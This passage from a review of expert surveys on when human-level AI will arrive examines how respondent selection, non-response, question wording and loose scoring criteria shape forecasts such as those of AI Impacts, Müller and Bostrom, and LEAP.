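| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | About 250 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
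| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The four groups had little in common, but their median dates for a 50% chance were all within ten years of each other. People at the philosophy conference were often critical of claims that progress would be easy, while those at the general intelligence conferences thought the field should be trying to build general intelligence. The medians for these two groups were eight years apart.

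The combined date of 2040 is nevertheless a product of who replied. The general intelligence group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the answers, and it was the only group with a median before 2048. Had all four groups replied at the same rate, the combined median would probably have been in the later 2040s. (Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers once for each.)

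The groups differed more about what would follow HLMI. The general intelligence group gave a median probability of 90% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the most cited authors gave 50%. The general intelligence group also put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome for humanity at 24% on average, compared with 8% among the most cited authors.

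Nobody can yet tell which group was the most accurate. All four 10% dates have passed, but a group that gives an event a 10% chance of happening by a certain date expects it not to happen by then. The earliest 50% date is still 14 years away.

Earlier polls suggest that the choice of conference can matter much more. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 people answered a question about when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, 50 said it would take more than 50 years and another 50 said it would never happen. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on general intelligence gave 2045 as the year with an even chance of AI doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The 2006 question probably described a harder task, since "every aspect" might include feelings or consciousness, so the choice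 of people explains only part of the difference.

### Open links, one industry and published authors

Pew Research Center and Elon University let invitees pass their questionnaires on to others, so they had little control over who took part. This seems to have made little difference, because in 2008 the experts alone gave nearly the same answers as all respondents. On the four items from that year with reasonably clear outcomes, the majorities were so large that counting only the experts would not have changed which forecasts were right.

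The World Economic Forum surveyed executives and experts from information and communications technology. They may have been well placed to judge how many people would be online, but the survey also covered liver transplants, censuses and company boards. No other group answered the same questions at the time, so we can't tell whether the survey's optimism came from the questions or from the respondents, who may have been swayed by belief in their own industry's products.

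AI Impacts has surveyed only people who recently published at a leading AI venue, so its surveys, unlike Pew's canvassings, have a defined population. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 authors' names and found email addresses for 92% of them. They also invited authors from four venues that the earlier surveys had left out. On average, forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from authors at the old and new venues differed by only about three months.

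The selection rule picks people who do AI research, whether or not they have thought about where the field is going. One paper is enough to qualify, so a doctoral student counts as much as the head of a laboratory. A leading engineer at a company that publishes little may not qualify. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive.

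### The people who did not answer

Most of the AI researchers whom AI Impacts invited did not reply. The response rate was 21% in 2016, when 352 of 1,634 authors answered, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. These rates are not unusual for a large survey of specialists, but they leave room for participation bias, which arises when people who answer hold different views from those who don't. For an average, the size of the bias is

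bias = (1 − r) × (average among respondents − average among non-respondents)

where r is the response rate. Suppose that 15% of invitees answer and give an event a 50% chance on average, while the other 85% would have given it 30%. The average for everyone would be 33%, so the survey's figure is 17 percentage points too high. A larger survey with the same response rate would have the same bias.

Organisers don't know what non-respondents think, but they can compare their backgrounds with those of respondents. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues compared 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen people who had not replied. The respondents averaged fewer citations (2,741 compared with 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 compared with 11.1), so senior researchers were somewhat underrepresented. But neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected high-level machine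 intelligence (HLMI), so including a few more senior researchers would probably not have changed the forecast much.

The checks for 2023 had similar results. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Grace and colleagues found no significant connection between most of the characteristics they measured and the HLMI forecasts. The main exception was where respondents had studied.

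The survey's organizers also took some care over the invitations. The emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". After a trial showed that a $50 reward substantially raised the response rate, the organizers offered it to everyone. Payment should attract some people who have little interest in the subject, and a survey like this needs them. Still, the emails linked to earlier, widely reported surveys, so anyone curious could find out what the questions would be about.

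These checks make a large bias less likely, but they can't rule out bias from interest in the subject, which can't be measured from a university web page. Grace and colleagues cite the small share of respondents who had thought a great deal about HLMI as evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate. This is reasonable evidence, although nobody knows the corresponding share among non-respondents. Interest was associated with different answers on at least one question. People who had thought a lot about whether AI might cause human extinction gave it a median chance of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it.

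Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails to 28 non-respondents from two of their groups, pressing them to answer, and got three replies. Two of the three expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than their group's median and the third expected it much later, but three replies are too few to draw any conclusion from. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, had refused outright: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

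His refusal points to a bias that demographic checks would miss, because somebody who finds the question foolish has little reason to spend time on it. Some sceptics took part, and 28 of the 170 answers for a 90% chance of HLMI were "never". But Müller and Bostrom excluded these answers when calculating the dates, as the World Economic Forum did in its survey. If they had counted "never" as later than any year, the median for a 90% chance would have been later than 2075.

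People can also drop out between rounds of a Delphi survey. In the tenth Japanese survey, 4,309 experts answered the first round in September 2014 and only 1,933 answered the second a month later, according to NISTEP. The forecasts for some topics moved later between the rounds. People may have changed their minds after seeing the group's answers, or those who had named early dates may have been less likely to return, so NISTEP analysed the two effects separately. The same problem was worse in RAND's automation panel.

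### Asia and North America

In the AI Impacts surveys, the largest difference between groups of respondents was by geography. In 2016, respondents who took their first degree in Asia predicted a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. The figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States, the two countries with the most respondents.

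The published forecast for all respondents was 45 years, or 2061, which was far from the view of either the North American or the Asian group. It also depended on how many people from each region happened to publish at two conferences. As a rough estimate, replacing a tenth of the sample, drawn from the North Americans, with people from Asia would have moved the combined date about four years earlier without any new information about AI.

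Among respondents whose region is known, the share who had studied in Asia rose from about 33% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. Over the same period, the combined forecast moved 14 years earlier, to 2047. Even if the regional gap in forecasts were still as wide as in 2016, the change in respondents would explain only two or three of those years, so most of the shift must have come from people giving earlier dates.

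By 2023 the gap had narrowed. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply than the average invitee, but with a gap of this size, correcting for that would move the overall date by less than a year.

The cause of the gap is unclear. It probably isn't a difference in knowledge of AI, because the respondents had published at the same conferences and many of those from Asia worked outside Asia. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could take over four particular occupations. The North American group gave later dates for all four, by less than six months for one and by about 10 to 15 years for the other three, so the gap probably doesn't come only from how the two groups read the question about HLMI.

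A 50% chance of HLMI by 2046 and a 50% chance by 2090 are very different forecasts of the same event, so they can't both be good. The combined forecast in 2023 was almost the same as the Asian group's seven years earlier. That mildly supports the Asian group's date, but the 2023 figure is also only a forecast, and both groups' dates may turn out to be too late.

### Whether specialists forecast better

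Each questionnaire in Japan's surveys covers a whole field, and those in the fifth survey had about 70 topics each. Nobody is a specialist in all of them, so respondents rate their own expertise on each topic. In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) used the fifth survey to study how expertise affects the results. They concluded that groups made up only of experts would make the survey more reliable.

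They almost certainly did not mean that experts' forecasts had proved more accurate, because their paper came out five years after the survey, when very few of the developments it asked about were due. A group can be reliable in the sense of giving consistent answers and still be wrong. In the 1970s, for example, the production engineers agreed on a date for automatic factories that turned out to be wrong.

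A Korean study still gives a reason to look at specialists separately. *An Analysis of the Reliability of Technology Forecasting Outcomes* (Yoon and Lee, 1998) examined a national forecast of industrial technology for 2010. Panel members with more expertise were more confident in their answers, and those with less expertise converged more. If this is typical, much of the agreement in a Delphi survey comes from the panelists who know least about the topic. They may be right to defer to the group, but their agreement adds very little evidence.

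Another Korean study, *A Study on the Analysis of Validity and Reliability* (2009), measured the accuracy of forecasts in information technology and biotechnology. It reports that accuracy varied with the field and the degree of expertise, though only some of the differences were statistically significant. This is better evidence than a finding about consistency, but it doesn't support a general rule that more expertise leads to better forecasts.

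Specialists may also have something to gain from predicting early dates. Britain ran a foresight programme in the 1990s to help set research priorities, so experts who made their field look promising might have hoped for more money. *The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) found the experts' estimates too optimistic and raised the possibility that some had gamed the exercise. Honest enthusiasm or underestimating how long development takes would produce the same early dates, so the dates alone can't show whether anyone did. Some of the company employees who answered Japan's surveys may also have had a motive to predict early dates.

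AI researchers' answers show only a faint sign of such an interest. Grace and colleagues report that researchers in industry gave HLMI a median 30% chance of being "on balance good" for humanity, while academics gave it 25%.

### A spreadsheet error

For several years, the best-known evidence on whether expertise matters in forecasting human-level AI came from a study of published predictions rather than a survey. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI from the 1950s onwards, 95 of which gave a usable date for human-level AI. They concluded that the experts' predictions contradicted each other and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed predictions.

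Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data had no column recording whether a person was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and its "expert authority" category contained 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts.

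The expert category covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts, while experts who did give reasons were counted as non-experts. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the criticism in a post titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

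Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them. Grace published his figures.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts look quite different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People who were trying to build general intelligence expected it soonest, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's survey. This may be because they knew more about it, or because people who think a goal is close are more likely to choose to work on it. Published predictions also have a selection effect, since someone with a striking date has more reason to publish than someone with no firm view.

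The correction therefore shows that the groups gave different forecasts, but not that any group's were more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala had also argued on theoretical grounds that experts are unlikely to forecast the arrival of AI well, and the spreadsheet error doesn't affect that argument.

### What has been tested against outcomes

A survey can show that the choice of respondents changes accuracy only if different groups forecast the same events and the outcomes are known. Few surveys meet both conditions. The clearest result is that participants in the 2022 tournament were much more accurate than the public, but they also spent months on the questions, so effort may explain part of the difference.

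Among well-informed people, the choice between experts and superforecasters changed accuracy on particular subjects, but neither group was better across the board.

Müller and Bostrom's four groups gave different answers, as did respondents from Asia and North America, but the evidence so far doesn't show which groups were more accurate. Answers did not vary noticeably with seniority or citations. The regional gap is therefore more useful as a measure of uncertainty than as a guide to whom to believe. When equally qualified people disagree by 44 years, a single combined date with a narrow margin of error gives a false impression of precision. The margin describes how well the survey measured average opinion, so a larger sample would shrink it without bringing the two groups' answers closer together.

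Older data may already allow a better test of regional differences. Germany's research ministry put the questions from Japan's fifth survey to German experts and published the results in August 1993, as Satoh, Taguchi and Kuwabara report in *Japanese and German Technology Forecast Survey (Mini-Delphi)*. Experts in both countries forecast the same topics at almost the same time, and most of the years forecast by the Japanese experts have now passed. If judges established when each predicted development happened, they could score both groups against the same outcomes.

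## How wording and loose criteria change the forecast and the score

Germany and Japan put the same questions to two groups of experts. In its surveys of machine learning researchers, AI Impacts instead split one group at random and asked each part about the same event in different words. Because the split was random, a large difference between the answers must come from the wording. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and in these surveys it amounted to decades. Loose wording also makes it harder to decide, when the forecast date arrives, whether the event happened.

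### A year or a probability

A fixed-probability question gives a probability, such as 50%, and asks for the year. A fixed-year question gives a year and asks for the probability. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers to both. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 40 years away. Respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at only 30%. (The two answers line up so neatly by accident. AI Impacts had meant to ask about 50 years, but a typo made it 40.)

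AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over particular jobs. The table compares the two groups wherever their answers cover the same length of time.

| Event | Years ahead | Chance, from people who named years | Chance, from people who gave probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines can do a truck driver's job | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Machines can do a truck driver's job | 20 | 90% | 75% |
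| Machines can do a shop assistant's job | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Machines can do a surgeon's job | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Machines can do a surgeon's job | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| Machines can do an AI researcher's job | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| Machines can do one of the last jobs to be automated | 50 | 10% | 3.5% |
| Machines can do every job | 50 | 10% | 3% |

The groups agreed about truck drivers ten years ahead. Everywhere else in the table, people who gave probabilities were more sceptical. The gaps were widest, at 40 percentage points, for surgeons and the respondents' own job, both 50 years ahead.

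For the narrower milestones, the effect is less regular. AI Impacts wrote that people "consistently" give later forecasts when asked for the probability of something happening by a fixed year. Levermore disagreed after checking ten of the 32 milestones, for which the fixed-year question produced a later forecast in five cases, the same forecast in three and an earlier one in two. For example, respondents asked to name years gave AI an even chance of writing a Top 40 song within ten years, while those asked for probabilities put that chance at 27.5%. But for a song that passes for Taylor Swift's, the fixed-year question produced the earlier forecast.

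Ten milestones are too few to provide strong evidence. Even if wording made no difference, five or more of the seven unequal pairs would lean towards "later" about 23% of the time. The full list is better evidence that the effect is common, even if it isn't uniform, because including the fixed-year answers cut the number of milestones with a median date within ten years from 28 to 20.

The effect of wording persisted in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that people asked to name years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while people asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers. Sarma and colleagues say that framing can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year gap here. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so their result should be compared with the 2023 survey's 2040 figure.

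Nobody has established why the wording matters so much. One plausible reason is that a fixed-probability question only makes sense to someone who expects the event to happen eventually. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 60% chance of ever arriving can't name the year when the chance reaches 90%, and may just write down a large number. The same person can answer a fixed-year question with a low probability, such as 5%. But fixed-year questions may also encourage people to give low probabilities for anything unfamiliar, so they aren't obviously better.

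The outcomes don't yet show which wording is more accurate. The ten-year date in the fixed-year questions passed in June 2026, so a few answers can now be compared. Alexander points out that respondents who named years gave AI an even chance of sorting unfamiliar images into classes by about 2020, while those given fixed years gave it the same chance by 2026. AI did this in 2021, which favours the respondents who named years. They also gave it a 90% chance of happening by early 2023, so at the ten-year mark they score 0.01 or better on that milestone, and the fixed-year group scores 0.25.

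Either group could score better on the Top 40 song, depending on whether AI could write one by June 2026. The 27.5% forecast scores 0.08 if it could not and 0.53 if it could, while the 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way (lower is better). For the four jobs, the two groups gave such similar chances for the first ten years that their scores will hardly differ. The wording made the most difference to forecasts that nobody can score for decades.

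### Every task or every job

The gap between 2040 and 2057 is small compared with the gap between the same survey's forecasts for HLMI and for the full automation of labour. AI Impacts put these two questions to different respondents. It defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation as the point when it would be possible, in every occupation, to build machines that "carry out the task" at a lower cost than people and do it better. It told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage.

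| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Full automation should not come later than HLMI. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, including talking to patients and deciding when not to operate, and the definition of full automation calls an occupation "the task". If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the surgeon's job and everybody else's. Full automation might come first, since some tasks belong to no occupation.

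Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they mention some differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so people asked about full automation may have allowed for wars or bans. This can't explain much. In 2016 the median answers gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100, which works out at roughly 57% within 50 years, compared with 10% for full automation. To account for the gap, respondents would have had to think that a disruption had a better than 80% chance of preventing automation for half a century, and few can have believed that.

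The order of the questions is a more convincing explanation. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asked respondents about truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers, and then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. In 2016 the median forecast was 100 years for that occupation and 90 for full automation. Full automation can't come before that occupation is automatable, so some respondents were clearly not working the answer out. They seem to have taken the hardest job they could think of and given a similar number, whereas people who answered about HLMI had no such job in mind.

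Respondents may also have read the questions as describing different events. "Every task" can suggest a long list of tests, and "every occupation" a world in which nobody works. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey said the opposite. If people who study these forecasts can make that mistake, respondents in a hurry could make it too. (Language models did most of the drafting of that review and people checked it, so it is weaker evidence about human readers than it seems.)

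Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. He compares them to the public in a 2010 poll, in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". Someone who has never thought about when machines will do everything can easily be swayed by a word or by the previous question. The effect of question order fits this explanation well, because people with firm views would have been harder to sway.

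The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations, because AI Impacts changed several things at once. It could test them by asking some people about full automation without the questions on particular jobs, and asking others about HLMI after those questions.

Answers to another question in the 2023 survey give some reason to trust the HLMI date more as a statement of what respondents believed. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own research areas had come since they started working in them. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. This extrapolation ignores any acceleration, though, and one area reaching human level is easier than all of them doing so.

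The choice of question even affects which way opinion seems to be moving. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the full automation date moved 28 years later. A journalist could have accurately reported either that researchers had hardly changed their minds or that they had become much more sceptical. The choice also affects the score. If machines become able to do every task in 2047, the 2023 HLMI forecast will look exactly right and the full automation forecast from the same year will look about 70 years too late.

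### What counts as having happened

The 2016 survey asked what was feasible, but scorers can see only what laboratories have shown them, so they may miss a milestone that is already feasible. On 1 March 2023, for example, Levermore could find no public case of an AI writing a high school history essay that earned high marks, so he counted that milestone as not reached. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks later. In the comments under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, he agreed that GPT-4 probably met the standard and had probably been finished by February. He kept his verdict because his rule was to count public achievements, although under the survey's wording the answer should almost certainly have been yes.

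Something can exist for years without being in general use. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) gives the example of flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then failed. A vaguer forecast that "we will have flying cars" could be scored as true or false, and the disputed items in the World Economic Forum's survey had much the same problem.

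"As well as a human" is just as ambiguous, because people differ so much in ability. Most of the 2016 milestones were defined by comparison with a particular kind of person. The laundry robot had to match the median shop employee, the translation system a fluent speaker with no training in translation, and the mathematics system the best entrants in a student competition. But the short labels that people use when scoring don't always keep these standards. Alexander's label for the laundry milestone is "as well as the best humans", which is much harder than the original. Levermore's label for reading aloud is "better than humans", while the survey only required that an expert listener couldn't tell the recording from a voice actor's. Both men had the full wording available, but somebody who scored from their tables would be judging the experts on forecasts they never made.

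Judges often call near misses "partly realised", which can obscure how much progress was made. In Mullins's example, a forecast says that solar cells will reach an efficiency of 40% by 2005, and they reach 36%, nine tenths of the predicted level. But if the best cells were already at 35% when the forecaster wrote, efficiency rose by only a fifth of the predicted amount. The label can also decide a survey's overall result. In Japan's fifth survey, the experts looked far too optimistic or somewhat too pessimistic depending on whether "partly realised" counted.

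Forecasts that bundle several claims cause a similar problem. Suppose a scenario makes four independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true. All four will come true only 41% of the time. A judge who requires all four will therefore mark the scenario wrong more often than not, while a judge who gives credit for each part will give the same scenario 80% on average. Many of Pew and Elon's scenarios had this form, and so do some of the 2016 milestones. The history essay milestone, for example, required an essay that would earn high grades and also get past plagiarism detectors.

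The obvious remedy for a forecast that bundles several claims is to score each claim separately. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, did this with fourteen published documents on international politics. One sentence in a 2007 American intelligence estimate stated that Iraq's neighbours were not likely to be a major driver of violence or of the prospects for stability. Lehner and colleagues split this into two events, one about violence and one about stability. Readers of the estimate thought it implied a probability of about 83% for each. The people who checked the outcomes judged the statement about stability true and the one about violence false, so the sentence would have been wrong if scored as a whole.

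### Two changed verdicts

How much these decisions matter depends on how confident the forecasters were. Levermore first gave the 2016 experts a Brier score of 0.19. Two days later he changed his verdicts on two milestones, beating the best StarCraft players and explaining the moves in a game, and the score rose to 0.21. He still counted ten milestones as reached, so he must have changed one verdict to reached and the other to not reached.

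The whole change comes from the explanations. Under Levermore's rounding, the experts had given the explanations a 10% chance and StarCraft a 50% chance. When the verdict on the explanations changed from no to yes, the score for that milestone went from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to an average over 32 milestones. The StarCraft decision didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores the same either way.

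Alexander's verdicts provide a further check, though they differ slightly between his article's tables for the 2016 and 2022 forecasts. All the lists agree on 27 of the 32 milestones. The table in this section shows the other five, and the 2016 experts' score under each list using Levermore's rounding.

| Milestone | Experts' chance | Levermore, 1 March | Levermore, 3 March | Alexander, 2016 table | Alexander, 2022 table |
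| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 50% | Yes | No | No | No |
| Explain its moves in a game | 10% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High-grade history essay | 10% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Video of a scene from a new angle | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical human | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Milestones reached | – | 10 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
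| Brier score | – | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Two careful people scoring the same forecasts within about four months of each other could therefore arrive at anything from 0.19 to 0.24. The experts look moderately good at 0.19, but 0.24 is hardly better than answering 50% to every question. Part of the difference comes from timing, since Alexander wrote after the release of GPT-4. The two men's judgments may also be closer than those of two strangers would be, because Alexander had commented on a draft of Levermore's post.

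The essay verdict was hard to settle even with evidence. One reader gave ChatGPT a question about whaling and the industrial revolution, and a friend who taught history gave the resulting essay 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. Another teacher had judged two ChatGPT essays to be below average. These are reasonable tests, but a different prompt or a more generous teacher could have reversed the verdict, which would have raised the score by 0.025.

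### How many old forecasts can be scored at all

Levermore had fairly precise milestones to work with, but reviewers of older technology forecasts usually have to start by finding checkable statements. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed the record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them, listing vague wording as the first reason.

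Several of Muehlhauser's examples are from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 report. One is a central data store with "wide access", which he quotes with a range of 1971 to 1991. If wide access means access for thousands of people, commercial databases met the description in the 1970s. If it means millions, online services met it by about 1990, near the end of the range. If it means billions, the forecast was more than a decade too early. Another example is "reliable" weather forecasts, with no standard of reliability. Muehlhauser accepts that a vague forecast can still be scored if every reasonable reading gives the same verdict, but often the verdicts differ.

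Even a precise forecast may be hard to check. A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Researchers who tried to verify this found two sources, but neither had a figure for exactly that year. Scoring a precise forecast also requires deciding how close is close enough. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast missed, but most people would call it a good one.

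The table shows how many forecasts survived in each of three reviews. The largest review is a 2012 extension of the project behind *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). The figures for that review come from *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026).

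| Review | Forecasts extracted | Judged specific enough | Given a verdict | Share with a verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 extension | 2,279 | 2,092 | 1,055 | 46% |
| Mullins | 769 | 761 | 435 | 57% |
| Lehner and colleagues | 237 | No separate check | 187 | 79% |

About half of the technology forecasts never got a verdict, partly because some were vague, but also because Mullins ran out of time and could not find good enough evidence for others. But the figures in the "specific enough" column are probably too high. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Mullins study, took his examples of hopelessly vague forecasts from its spreadsheet. Lehner and colleagues got their higher share partly by accepting one rater's verdict as long as the other didn't contradict it. When both raters gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time.

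The missing half of the forecasts could bias the results in either direction. Forecasters who commit to a date and a number may know more than those who don't, which would make the scored forecasts better than average. On the other hand, proof that something happened is often easier to find than proof that it didn't.

Reviewers who reach verdicts can still get very different success rates. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 predictions for 2020 from 1990s publications, including one novel. They left out statements that were too vague, such as "growing role of information", and removed qualifiers from the rest, so a forecast that a technology was possible if research went well became a forecast that it would be available. Ten senior US Army scientists then scored the predictions from 0 to 1, giving partial credit when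 a technology did only some of what was forecast.

The average of these scores puts the forecasts at 76% accurate. The figure rises to 81% if every prediction that got at least half marks counts as correct, and to 89% if every prediction that pointed to a field of research still active and making progress counts. The 89% figure is nearly worthless as a measure of accuracy, because a predicted laser weapon would count as correct while research on it continued to progress, even if the weapon was never built.

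Kott and Perconti contrast their 76% with the 14% success rate that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts eleven or more years ahead, but the two studies defined success differently. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if it missed the actual date of the event by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For a prediction made in 1990 about 2010, the event had to happen between 2004 and 2016. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology was ready by the target year, so they would count the forecast as a success if the technology arrived in 2000, while Fye and colleagues would not.

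The 30% rule is also stricter than it looks. Suppose a technology has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already, and a forecaster correctly names the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The technology will arrive within the permitted range only about 21% of the time, so 14% is not so far below what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score.

The choice of test can change which forecasting method seems best. Fye and colleagues found that events predicted by experts were the most likely to have happened at all, while forecasts from numerical trends were the most accurate about dates. Experts will therefore look better in a review that counts whatever was eventually realised, as NISTEP's panels did, than in one that checks the dates.

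Loose criteria do less harm when a reviewer compares two kinds of forecast under the same rules. Kott and Perconti found that predictions about information, such as sensors and communications, did better than those about physical things, such as vehicles and weapons. The success rates were 95% and 70% when half marks counted as successes, and 84% and 63% when they didn't, so the gap only narrowed from 25 percentage points to 21. A finding that experts do better on one subject than on another therefore deserves more trust than a statement that they were right 76% of the time.

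### What precision costs

Precise questions make forecasts easier to check, but several forecasters told Lehner and colleagues, with some justification, that strict definitions would stop them from saying what they meant. For example, "backing down" means that a government will accept something worse than it wanted. That is hard to define in a rule, because both sides in a negotiation usually claim success. A rule about signing a treaty by a certain date would be easy to check, but a government can sign a treaty without backing down.

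RAND's panel had the same difficulty with its IQ machine. The question had a clear answer, but a machine could pass the test and still be unable to do an ordinary day's work. Benchmarks have this weakness today. A forecast of a score on a set of programming problems is quick to check, but most readers want to know whether companies will still need programmers, and the score is little help in judging that.

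Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues note that leading ones often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and that test questions leak into the models' training data. If a survey asked in 2026 about a benchmark score in 2036, AI would probably get nearly everything right within a few years, and the score couldn't measure any progress after that. Long-range questions need targets that will still be meaningful when the date arrives, and those are the hardest to define. Muehlhauser points out that even a skilled question writer may need a great deal of effort to turn a vague expectation into a precise forecast.

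Some questions are both clear and meaningful. It is easy to check whether a robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee, and a robot that does is clearly useful. For broader questions, organisers can name judges in advance and keep them from seeing the forecasts, as Lehner and colleagues did. Muehlhauser warns that paying people to judge forecasts can be prohibitively expensive. Judges will also disagree about some answers, but organisers can at least measure that disagreement and publish it with the score, whereas an exact benchmark result gives readers no sign that the benchmark measured the wrong thing.

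## What the record implies for current forecasts of human-level AI

LEAP has named its own panelists in advance as the judges of a very broad question, whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In April and May 2026, it asked them how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, while the median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047.

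### What the latest dates refer to

LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The year 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100, and quoting it without that condition makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. Multiplying the 80% chance that the panel agrees before 2100 by the 50% chance that, if so, it agrees by 2050 gives a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% only in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two parts may come from different people. The table applies the same multiplication to the experts' other dates.

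| Survey | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, summer 2022 | HLMI | 50% by 2060 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065, 80% before 2100 |

LEAP's experts gave a later date than the researchers surveyed in 2023, for what is mostly an easier target. Unlike HLMI, LEAP's AGI needs no body and can cost more than human workers. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that most of the panel accept it, but these stricter conditions hardly seem enough to add ten years. Some of the difference probably comes from who answered and how the organisers asked.

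The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues report that it then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and summed up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the date moved earlier again. But the forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones moved later. In the 2023 survey, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers expected this in 27 years, or about 2050. A year later they expected it in about 2054.

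### From 1,714 answers to one year

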